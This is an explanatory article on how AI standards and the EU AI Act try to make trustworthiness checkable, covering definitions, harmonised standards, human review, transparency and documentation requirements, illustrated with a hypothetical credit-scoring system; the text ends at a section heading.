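# Trustworthiness as a target of AI standards: transparency, robustness and human review of automated decisions

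## What AI standards are and how they define trustworthiness

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body, working by consensus, sets out how to make, describe or test something. Standards specify, for example, the dimensions of a shipping container, the strength of a helmet or the format of a digital photograph. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are newer and have a more unusual aim, which is to turn "trustworthy", a term of praise, into requirements that someone can check a system against.

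AI standards matter most where software helps make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit payment. Lawmakers have often addressed the risk of wrong decisions by requiring a person to check the software's output. Standards bodies then have to specify what that person needs and how an inspector could tell whether the checking works. It is far from clear that human reviewers do catch wrong decisions, and much of the value of these standards depends on whether they do.

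### Kinds of standard and the bodies that write them

A standard's force depends first on what kind of document it is. A technical report surveys a subject and contains no requirements, so nobody can comply with it. An international standard may contain requirements, which its drafters mark with "shall", while they use "should" for recommendations. Even so, an international standard isn't binding by itself. Countries can choose whether to adopt it, and companies follow it because a customer, an insurer or a law gives them a reason to.

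The number of a European Standard begins with "EN", or "prEN" if it is a draft. The national standards bodies that belong to the European standards organisations have agreed to give each European Standard the status of a national standard, according to a notice on the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft standard on quality management. They must also withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. European Standards are still voluntary for companies.

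The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee of the joint committee on information technology run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In July 2026 it had 44 published standards and 48 in development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public portal on standards and quality. Its European counterpart, JTC 21, had 18 published and 35 in development. The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC) set up JTC 21 in June 2021. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join through their national standards bodies and draft its texts. JTC 21's work overlaps with SC 42's by design, because its remit includes adopting SC 42's texts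 where they suit European law.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency within the Department of Commerce. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is relevant here for its vocabulary. The framework is a voluntary guide and contains no requirements that an organization could be certified against.

Standards also differ in what they are about. A product requirement concerns the system: that it records each use, say, or that its error rate stays below a stated figure on a stated test. A management-system standard concerns the organisation: that somebody is responsible for risk, that staff write down test results, that complaints reach a person who can act on them. ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in 2023, is a management-system standard, and a company can obtain a certificate for it from an auditor. (There is a standard for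 the auditors too, ISO/IEC 42006.)

Such a certificate is evidence about a firm's procedures, not a judgment of the system itself. A firm can follow all its procedures and still sell a system that gives bad advice. The gap between procedures and results is wide in human review. An auditor of procedures can confirm that a reviewer exists, has had training and signs a form without learning how many wrong decisions the reviewer lets through.

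### Three definitions of trustworthiness

SC 42's starting point is ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 technical report that surveys trustworthiness in AI. It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", so an expectation that nobody can check does not count. A bank, its regulator and a loan applicant may expect different things of the same credit-scoring system, and under a note to the definition, the relevant characteristics can vary with the sector, product and technology. Another note gives reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality and usability as examples. Most of these would apply equally to IT systems that don't use AI. The report's scope excludes specifying levels of trustworthiness, so it contains no threshold that a system could pass.

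NIST's framework gives different standing to its seven characteristics of trustworthiness. Validity and reliability form the base, because NIST reasons that a system that does its job badly is not worth trusting, however well its makers explain it. Accountability and transparency apply to all the others. NIST also treats conflict among the characteristics as normal. For example, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. NIST leaves each organisation to choose a balance that suits its setting.

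The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed in 2018, based its account of trustworthiness on ethics and fundamental rights. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for meeting that definition. The guidelines had no legal force, but the European law that followed took much of its vocabulary from them.

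| | ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020) | NIST framework (2023) | Expert group's guidelines (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of document | International technical report | Voluntary US guide | Ethics guidelines |
| The list | Reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality, usability | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed | Transparency; accountability; human agency and oversight; privacy and data governance; technical robustness and safety; fairness, including diversity and non-discrimination; the well-being of society and the environment |
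| Headings found only here | Availability, integrity, authenticity, quality, usability | Validity; explainability and interpretability as a characteristic of their own | Human agency and oversight; data governance; societal and environmental well-being |
| Notable absence | Fairness, human oversight | Human oversight | Usability |

Transparency, accountability, privacy and safety appear in all three lists. Robustness, a system's ability to maintain its performance when inputs or conditions change, is a heading in the European guidelines. NIST covers it under validity and reliability, while the ISO/IEC list omits it but includes the related terms reliability and resilience. The ISO/IEC list also omits fairness, although the body of the report discusses bias.

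The most consequential difference concerns human oversight, meaning all the arrangements by which people monitor, correct or stop an AI system, including human review, in which a person examines a particular output. Only the European guidelines make oversight part of what "trustworthy" means. ISO/IEC TR 24028 discusses points at which a human can take control, and NIST expects organisations to define and document their oversight processes, but both treat oversight as a means to something else, such as safety or reliability. If oversight is only a means, evidence that reviewers miss errors is a reason to look for a better one, whereas if oversight is a requirement, the same evidence is a reason to do it differently but not to drop it.

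### How the AI Act gives standards legal effect

The European Union adopted the expert group's position on this point in the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, which sorts systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels, from banned uses to those with minimal risk. The law places the heaviest technical requirements on high-risk systems, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams, rates creditworthiness or assists in robotic surgery.

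Most duties fall on either the provider or the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. A company that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and the employer that runs it on applicants is a deployer.

The Act states its requirements in broad terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has formally requested in support of a law. For the AI Act the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas:

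- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record-keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment, the procedure that shows that a system meets the requirements

One of the expert group's seven requirements, societal and environmental well-being, has no counterpart in the ten areas. JTC 21 has a draft standard on evaluating the environmental impact of AI, prEN 18287, but it does not correspond to any item in the Commission's request.

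A harmonised standard acquires legal effect in several steps. JTC 21 drafts it, with Commission officials attending only as observers. National members then comment and vote at a stage called the Enquiry. A second, formal vote normally follows, but under an exceptional decision of October 2025, CEN and CENELEC may skip it when the Enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that comments from the Enquiry are then deferred to the next version of the standard. After publication, the Commission assesses the text against the law and, only if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The citation gives the standard legal effect by creating a presumption of conformity. Authorities then presume that anyone who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. As the European Commission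 explains, an authority that thinks a system breaks the law has the burden of proving it. An annex to each cited standard maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses, so that a provider can see how far the presumption extends.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may show compliance in another way, at its own expense and risk. Most providers of high-risk systems outside the regulated-product sectors assess their own conformity. Under the Act as passed in 2024, however, a provider of a biometric system may do so without an outside body only if it has applied harmonised standards or their official substitute.

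The presumption is also limited in a way that affects human review. The European Commission's revised request of 2025 tied it to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which describe what a high-risk system must be like when the provider hands it over. Article 26 separately requires the deployer to assign competent, trained people to oversee the system. Compliance with a harmonised standard can therefore show, in effect, that a tool is fit for a person to oversee, but not whether an employer gives that person enough time or the authority to overrule it.

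Makers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have no harmonised standards to follow. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any. It points these companies to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

### The drafts behind Articles 12 to 15

Four articles of the Act contain the requirements closest to trustworthiness as the three lists describe it. Article 12 covers record-keeping, Article 13 transparency towards deployers, Article 14 human oversight, and Article 15 accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. JTC 21's main project for these articles is prEN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework". An earlier plan, still on record at the Serbian standards institute (ISS), covered logging, transparency and human oversight in a single Part 1. By July 2026 each had its own part.

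| AI Act | Requirement in brief | Draft standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system can record events automatically | prEN 18229-1, Logging; ISO/IEC 24970, AI system logging | Enquiry; final draft (both June 2026) |
| Article 13 | Deployers get the information they need to interpret and use the output | prEN 18229-2, Transparency | In development (July 2026) |
| Article 14 | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | prEN 18229-3, Human oversight | In development (July 2026) |
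| Article 15, accuracy | Accuracy suits the system's purpose | prEN 18281, for computer vision only | In development (July 2026) |
| Article 15, robustness | The system withstands errors, faults and changed conditions | No dedicated draft in Luxembourg's list | Unclear |
| Article 15, cybersecurity | The system withstands attack | prEN 18282, Cybersecurity specifications | In development (July 2026) |

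Standards for logging are the furthest along. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the European draft had reached the Enquiry stage and its international companion the final-draft stage, and that both serve Article 12. DIN, the German standards body, put the draft on sale the same month as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). According to the scope note in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which again means primarily providers.

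The Commission asked for specifications on both accuracy and robustness, but as of July 2026 Portail Qualité's list of standards included no part of prEN 18229 on either. The list covers only "major" standards, so a further part may well exist outside it. It does include some texts on measurement. For accuracy, there are prEN 18281 on computer vision and two international drafts, ISO/IEC 23282 on language processing and ISO/IEC 4213 on classification and similar tasks. For robustness, there is the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks, which is already published. The ISO/IEC documents give a provider no presumption of conformity unless CEN and CENELEC adopt them and the Commission then cites them. The list therefore contained no European text that would settle what "robust" means under Article 15.

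### The first harmonised standard and the new dates

One harmonised standard for the AI Act exists, EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for providers. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and it was published by the end of July. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October, according to the digital regulation database Digital Policy Alert (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, gives October as the month of publication, but that is when the standard gained legal effect. The timeline lists all the other standards that the Commission requested for high-risk systems as still in development.

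EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to run a quality management system. SC 42 already had a management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but the European Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's requirements and asked for a new one. EN 18286 is much closer to the law, but it is still a standard about procedures. It does not settle how good a system's logs must be or what a reviewer must be able to see on the screen, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in saying that it "changes everything". It is also unclear how much presumption of conformity a provider gains from following EN 18286 alone, because the Commission's request tied the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, which do not include Article 17. The provider gains no presumption for logging, transparency, oversight or robustness.

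The missing standards had already contributed to delays in the law. CEN and CENELEC missed a first deadline of April 2025 and a second in August 2025. The EU then postponed the rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI". Its preamble gives the late standards as one reason that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring and credit scoring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside products already covered by their own safety legislation moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

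The European Parliament adopted its position on this regulation on 16 June 2026, and the Council made its decision on 29 June, according to the text from the Council of the EU (2026). European Parliament Research gives the adoption date as 29 May, which cannot be right because it precedes both steps. The Official Journal published the regulation, dated 8 July, on 24 July. The regulation entered into force three days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text.

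The same regulation loosened the duty on "AI literacy", which affects reviewers. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it; now they need only take measures to support its development. Deployers of high-risk systems must also assign competent people to oversee them, a separate and more specific requirement that will matter more once it applies.

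The new dates are fixed, whether or not JTC 21 has finished its work. If the drafts on transparency and human oversight are still unfinished in December 2027, providers of hiring and credit systems will still have to meet Articles 13 and 14, and will have to argue that they comply from the text of the law alone. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" in that case, which would carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards.

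## Conceptual arguments about whether trustworthiness can be standardised

ISO/IEC defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, which suggests a simple procedure of finding out what people expect of a system, writing it down and testing for it. Some philosophers object that a machine isn't the sort of thing that can deserve trust. Legal scholars raise an objection that is harder to answer. They tend to accept the word but point out that somebody has to decide how much error or unfairness is acceptable, and they doubt that a technical committee or the company selling the system should do it.

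### Whose expectations count

ISO/IEC TR 24028, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reproduces unchanged, counts as a stakeholder anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it or believe themselves affected. It adds that some stakeholders may not know that the system exists. This is hard to reconcile with a definition of trustworthiness based on stakeholders' expectations, because a person who has never heard of a system has no expectations of it. Somebody must supply expectations on that person's behalf, and the text doesn't specify who.

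"Verifiable" also implies that someone has first turned an expectation into a written requirement, because the report defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils "specified requirements". The verifier takes that requirement as given. People's expectations are also not always a good guide to what a system should do. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) reviews a study by Kennedy and colleagues in which respondents judged tools that predict reoffending. Respondents minded missed offenders more than false alarms, whereas many criminal-law systems treat false alarms as the worse error.

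A hypothetical lender uses a credit-scoring system on 10,000 applicants, of whom 9,000 would repay a loan and 1,000 would not. The system approves 8,000 people, and 200 of them default. The lender expected fewer than 3% of approved loans to default, and the actual rate is 2.5%, so the system is trustworthy by the lender's measure.

The system refuses the other 2,000 applicants, 1,200 of whom would have repaid. An applicant who expects a loan if she can afford one has reason to complain, since six in ten refusals are mistakes. Suppose also that 1,000 of the 9,000 creditworthy applicants arrived in the country recently and have short credit records. The system refuses 400 of these (40%) but only 800 of the other 8,000 (10%). The lender is pleased with the system, but a supervisor who expects creditworthy people to have similar chances, whatever their background, would fail it.

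Requiring expectations to be verifiable doesn't settle this disagreement and may favour the lender. The lender can read its default rate from its own accounts, but to find out how many refused applicants would have repaid, it would have to lend to a sample of them or estimate the number from other data. The applicant's expectation may therefore narrow to something easier to check, such as receiving a letter that gives a reason.

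TR 24028 says that it is not enough to speak of trustworthy AI without specifying "who trusts whom in what aspects" of its development and use. The report gives no reason for leaving levels of trustworthiness out of its scope, but the text suggests two. Stakeholders rank the characteristics of trustworthiness differently, partly because they hold different values, and in 2020 the report described quantifiable measures of quality as "yet to be established".

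Measurement has improved since then. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) cites work by Rabanser and colleagues, who measured AI agents on dimensions such as robustness and safety and combined the results into a composite assessment. But any composite depends on how much weight each dimension gets, and the paper treats these weights as varying with the designer and the context. To give the credit system a single trustworthiness level, someone would have to decide how much wrongly refusing newcomers matters relative to the lender's losses, and better measurement cannot settle that.

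### Trust and reliance

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that AI can be reliable but never trustworthy. On Ryan's account, if you trust someone to do something, you are confident that they will do it, you believe they are competent, and you are vulnerable if they let you down. You could have the same attitude to a lift. But when you trust a person, you also count on them to act for the right sort of reason, and they can betray you, so you may feel betrayed when a friend tells your secret rather than just disappointed, as you are when a lift breaks down.

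Philosophers disagree about what the right sort of reason is. Ryan draws on Annette Baier for the view that a trusted person acts out of goodwill towards you. Ryan associates Onora O'Neill with a different view, on which the trusted person has a normative commitment to you and can be blamed for breaking it. Ryan argues that AI fails on both views because it feels no goodwill and cannot bear responsibility. The argument is explicitly about "narrow" AI, built for limited tasks, so it applies to credit-scoring systems but less clearly to the general-purpose agents of 2026.

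A standards body can accept nearly all of this. TR 24028 defines trust as the degree of confidence that a product or system "will behave as intended", which has nothing to do with motives. Ryan would call that reliance, but reliance is what an inspector can test. In a distinction Ryan adopts, O'Neill expects competent people with the same evidence to agree about whether something is reliable, but not about whether to trust it. A standard needs agreement of the first kind, since two assessors should reach the same verdict on the same system.

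Motives also matter less to a regulator. Ryan repeats an example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Ryan says they can rely on him but don't trust him. If a lender behaves equally well out of the same fear, the regulator has secured what the law requires.

Other writers defend applying the word "trustworthy" to AI. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, which examines public perceptions of an AI tool for use in childbirth, agrees that only moral agents can be trustworthy, but adds that people who call a device trustworthy may be referring indirectly to the people and processes behind it. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* argues that certification turns reliance into something more than reliance, because someone has given an assurance. For most high-risk systems, though, the provider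 gives that assurance.

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, defend a theory on which machines can be trustworthy in their own right. *Beyond the algorithm* explains that, on this theory, being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and a machine's obligations come from its functions. Some functions come from the designer's intentions and others from a history of successful performance. Goodwill can add to trustworthiness but isn't essential. The theory answers Ryan, but it offers the loan applicant very little. If the designer built the credit system to limit defaults, the system may be fulfilling its obligations when it refuses 1,200 people who would have repaid.

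Ryan also has a practical worry that calling a technology trustworthy diverts attention from the people who should answer for it. ISO/IEC TR 24028 gives this some support. It defines accountability as a property that lets people trace an entity's actions to that entity, and a log can provide that without anyone having to answer for a decision. The AI Act is less open to the criticism because it places its duties on providers and deployers. Ryan would prefer to speak of "reliable AI" and to keep trust for organisations and the people in them. Standards bodies could easily adopt that wording, but they would still have to decide how reliable a system must be.

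Greater reliability can also make human review harder. TR 24028 observes that very reliable systems encourage over-reliance, as in aviation, and that this can cause failures in situations the system was not built to handle. A provider who improves a system may therefore reduce its errors but also make the reviewer less likely to catch those that remain.

### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues mainly argue that the AI Act conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. They start from the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which treated trust as a precondition for the technology's adoption. In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission promised trustworthiness through conformity assessment. The proposal banned systems with unacceptable risks and allowed high-risk systems onto the market if their remaining risks were acceptable, so "trustworthy"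 in effect came to mean "acceptably risky". Article 9 of the Act as adopted still requires remaining risks to be acceptable.

The problem, Laux and colleagues argue, is that someone has to judge what is acceptable. Under the proposal, the developer mostly made this judgement, sometimes with an outside body, and the people subject to the system's decisions had no defined role. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius had warned in 2021 about leaving such judgements to private bodies. Laux and colleagues cite them on the rationale for doing so, that developers supposedly have more relevant expertise than a public authority. But expertise about a model does not determine how many creditworthy people a lender may turn away.

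Laux and colleagues also object to judging trustworthiness by a single yes-or-no assessment before sale. They think that establishing and maintaining trustworthiness takes repeated checks, communication and accountability.

Laux and colleagues add that people may trust a system that doesn't deserve it. In a Japanese experiment by Aoki, more people preferred an AI-assisted care plan to one prepared without AI when they were assured that a human was still in the decision loop. Laux and colleagues point out that such an assurance could raise trust even if the human has little or no effect on the outcome. However, the evidence on public trust is thin: only nine empirical papers met all the criteria of their review, and none of the studies they reviewed had participants from the EU.

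The charge of conflation is more convincing against the Commission's rhetoric than against the law itself. Engineers have long defined safety in terms of tolerable risk, and TR 24028 adopts their definition, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". No useful system is free of risk, so any safety law needs a threshold. *Beyond trustworthy AI* also notes that the Act sets no explicit policy goal about human trust, even though Article 1 speaks of promoting trustworthy AI. If that is right, wary citizens are not in themselves a sign that the law has failed. Neither point settles who should set the risk threshold. The final Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation and lets anyone complain to an authority, but neither right gives them a say in how much error is acceptable.

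### Value judgements in standards

In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) examine how standards bodies could handle "hard normative questions", which force them to endorse one reading of a contested concept, such as fairness, or to rank competing interests. Whether a lender may refuse 40% of creditworthy newcomers and 10% of everyone else is one such question.

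Laux and colleagues doubt that a standards body would have the legitimacy to settle ethical questions, or that its members could agree. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group, with 52 members and nine months to work, failed to agree on uses of AI to rule out and settled for a list of "critical concerns". Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, warn that standards could be too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of systems and values. They think European bodies have an advantage over ISO, because EU fundamental rights give them some direction and they don't need worldwide agreement. But they also report that some commentators doubt whether technical steps can do justice to rights that depend so heavily on context.

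Another course is to follow whatever consensus already exists in laws and treaties. Laux and colleagues illustrate this with ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility. ISO's consumer-policy committee had recommended a certifiable management-system standard. An advisory group with members from business, labour and civil society objected that ISO had no authority to set social obligations, and ISO published a guidance document without requirements. Drafters working on the AI Act can't retreat in the same way. As the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* points out, a document that contains only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. (The centre is the Commission's research service, although the brief gives its authors' own views.)

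Laux and colleagues prefer "ethical disclosure by default", in which a standard would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and would leave the ethical decision to local people with the legitimacy to make it. This approach suits a court or city council choosing software, since it already answers to the public in some way. It suits private lending less well, because the local decision-maker is the lender, whose interests conflict with the applicant's. Disclosure would help there only if a supervisor or court also received the results and could act on them.

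### What an assessor could fail

Defenders of standards reply that the critics want something a general standard was never meant to provide. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a standard for all sectors cannot contain meaningful performance thresholds, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. It can, however, prescribe how to test a system, what to record and how to argue from the evidence to a claim. A second, sector-specific document would then set the thresholds. For hospital triage, it might set the minimum share of sick patients the system must flag and of healthy patients it must clear.

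They also adjust the usual idea of a repeatable test, because an AI system can give different outputs for the same input. They would instead require its measured properties, such as its error rate, to stay stable under controlled variation.

The Joint Research Centre similarly argues that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, but should ensure that the provider's choices are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". On robustness, *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) also calls for clear requirements under which providers select the relevant tests, metrics and thresholds. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) predicts that harmonised standards on accuracy will likewise support procedural compliance and leave the key choices to providers, and ultimately to enforcement agencies, but it is more critical of this outcome.

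A fair test of this position is to ask what an assessor could fail a system for. Suppose the provider of the credit-scoring system applies for assessment under three versions of a standard. The first prescribes only a method, including a test of error rates by group. The second adds criteria for a good justification, and the third adds a numerical limit.

| What the assessor finds | Method only | Method and criteria for the justification | Method, criteria and a limit |
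|---|---|---|---|
| The provider reports no error rates by group | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| A repeat test gives results outside the stated range | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The system misses the limit that the provider chose | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The provider chose to allow 40% wrongful refusals among newcomers, gave a reason and met that figure | Pass | Depends on the criteria | Fail, if the standard's limit is lower |

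The defenders are therefore partly right. A method alone would catch careless providers and some dishonest ones, and it would reveal the 40% to a supervisor, who could act on it. But it would not catch a provider who openly chooses a bad threshold and meets it.

Setting criteria for the justification looks like the most promising way to narrow that gap. Without them, a provider could satisfy "demonstrably appropriate" by doing little more than writing down a reason. A provider might have to show, for example, that no available alternative treated newcomers better at a similar default rate, or that the system wrongly refuses no more newcomers than the loan officers it replaces. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes conceptual tests for appropriate risk mitigation and discusses the rule in safety regulation that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

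The presumption of conformity makes this more serious. A provider who follows a cited standard and chooses a threshold of 40% could claim the presumption, and any authority that objected would bear the burden of proof. Leaving the threshold "to the law" would then favour the provider. Drafters could prevent this by stating in the annex that maps the standard's clauses to the Act that the standard covers how to measure accuracy but not whether the result is good enough. Bisconti and Galisai want that mapping to be traceable clause by clause, and warn that a vague one weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

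The same problem would arise with human review. The Joint Research Centre expects standards to set criteria for testing whether oversight measures work, with people taking part where necessary. A standard could require the provider to plant known errors among a system's outputs and count how many the reviewers catch. An assessor could fail a provider who never ran the test. But if the provider had declared that catching three errors in ten was enough, and the reviewers did so, the assessor would need a further rule to fail the system.

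### Conflicts between properties

Thresholds are even harder to set when improving one property makes another worse. Suppose the credit system described above is a scorecard, which adds up points for a dozen factors such as income and missed payments. A refused applicant can see exactly where she lost points. The provider also has a more complex model that produces the same 200 defaults but wrongly refuses 900 creditworthy people instead of 1,200. However, its explanations only approximate how it reached its score.

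The lender would probably choose the complex model, as would the 300 people who get a loan only under it. Someone whom both models refuse would be better off with the scorecard, because she could find a mistake in her file and contest it. No test result shows how many wrongful refusals a clear explanation is worth. A supervisor might also reject any such trade-off if the law gives the applicant a right to an adequate explanation. The High-Level Expert Group took that view of certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity. Laux and colleagues note that its guidelines treat these rights as absolute and say that a system should not go ahead in a form that would require trading them away.

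The Joint Research Centre asks standards to capture such trade-offs explicitly, and *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* argues that providers should declare and justify them in a comparable format, so that oversight bodies can audit them consistently across providers. In this case, a standard could require the provider to build and test the simpler model and report the difference. If the scorecard were just as accurate, there would be no conflict, and the provider would have little excuse for using the complex model. If the difference really were 300 people, the trade-off would remain, but the supervisor would know its size.

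Reviewers can compare each scorecard entry with the applicant's file, but they have only an approximate explanation of the complex model to work from. That may not lead them to catch more errors with the scorecard, so the provider could measure this in the same test.

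## Transparency and logging: what the texts require and what audits of disclosure have found

The choice between the scorecard and the complex credit model concerned one kind of transparency, the explanation of a single result. Laws and standards also use the word for at least three other things, and a company can do well at one kind while neglecting the rest. An employer might use software to sort job applications, for example. Explaining a result means telling a particular applicant why she ranked below the cut-off. Transparency can also mean that the employer tells applicants it uses the software, that the provider gives the employer a document describing what the software does and how often it errs, or that the software keeps records from which an investigator could later work out what happened to an application.

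| Kind of transparency | Main recipient | AI Act | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is in use | The person affected | Articles 26 and 50 | She knows about the software but not whether it works |
| Documentation | The deployer | Article 13 | The employer knows the error rate but not which applicants it affects |
| Explanation of one output | The person affected, or a reviewer | Article 86; partly Articles 13 and 14 | The stated reason may not be the one that moved the score |
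| Records | The provider, the deployer and the authorities | Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Nobody looks at them |

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how a system was built and how it behaved. It depends mostly on logging, whereas a reviewer who has to catch a wrong rejection depends more on documentation and explanation.

### What the instructions for use must contain

Article 13 of the AI Act deals mainly with documentation. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and the provider must supply instructions for use that contain at least:

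- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's intended purpose
- the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect, with any known circumstances that could affect them
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where applicable, the system's technical capability to provide information that helps explain its output
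- when appropriate, its performance for particular people or groups
- when appropriate, specifications for the input data and relevant information about the training, validation and test data
- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output
- any changes to the system that the provider had already planned at the first conformity assessment
- the human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpreting outputs
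- the computing resources the system needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance
- where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs

An assessor can fail a provider who leaves out an item on this list, but it's harder to fail one who supplies unhelpful information. Suppose a provider reports in the instructions that its hiring tool is 92% accurate. If only 8% of applicants are suitable for the job, a tool that rejects everybody is also 92% accurate. A recruiter would need to know how many suitable applicants the tool rejects, but Article 13 doesn't prescribe a metric, and it requires figures for performance by group only "when appropriate".

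The instructions required by Article 13 go to the employer, not to the applicant, and the article does not require the system to explain each output. The right to an explanation comes from a separate article, and courts have begun to interpret similar rights under older law.

### Standards for documentation and explanation

Standards can make "transparent" checkable by listing the information that someone could disclose. ISO/IEC 12792 does this with a taxonomy of transparency for AI systems. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists the standard as a final European draft in June of that year. The taxonomy sorts information by whether it concerns the system's context, the system as a whole, the model inside it or the datasets. With a shared list, an employer and a provider can at least agree on what is missing. But a taxonomy doesn't settle how much a provider must disclose, or to whom,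 so two providers could both use it correctly and disclose very different amounts.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 separately for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, level 1 is roughly a manual with example scenarios, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, the user can ask why the system has just done something and get a brief, immediate answer. At level 4, the user can also ask what the system would do in a hypothetical case. At level 5, the system continuously explains its behavior and adapts the explanation to the user.

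An assessor can easily check these levels by pressing the button and seeing whether an explanation appears. A hiring tool can also reach level 4 for recruiters and level 1 for the public, which is more informative than a single grade. But a higher level means only that the tool can explain more, which may or may not lead to better decisions. For example, a recruiter could ask a level 4 tool many hypothetical questions and still confirm the wrong rejections.

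ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification, covers explanation in more detail. It describes methods for explaining a model's behaviour and gives guidance on which ones suit which purposes at each stage of a system's life. A developer looking for a fault may want to know which inputs most affected the scores in general, while an applicant may want to know what change in her CV would have got her an interview. The specification should help a provider choose a suitable explanation for each. A later section discusses experiments on whether any of these methods help reviewers catch errors.

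None of these three documents by itself creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European text prEN 18229-2 is meant to do that for Article 13, but little more than its scope is public. According to DIN, it contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on transparency for any sector and, like the part on logging, is mainly for providers. DIN's entry is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", probably left over from an earlier plan. As recently as March 2026, a record at the Serbian standards institute put transparency in Part 3, with human oversight.

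DIN dates the draft edition of Part 2, the transparency standard, to January 2027. The logging part is planned to take about a year from the start of its Enquiry to publication. At that pace, the transparency standard would appear around the start of 2028. Article 13 begins to apply to hiring tools in December 2027, so the standard would appear close to or after that date, and the Commission would still have to assess and cite it.

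In the United States, NIST is trying to speed up an earlier stage of standards development through its "zero drafts" project, which began in 2025. It prepares preliminary texts with public comment and gives them to standards bodies as a starting point. NIST has published an outline for one of these texts, on documentation of AI models and datasets. The outline is a proposal for a standard, so no provider can yet comply with it.

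### The draft logging standard, step by step

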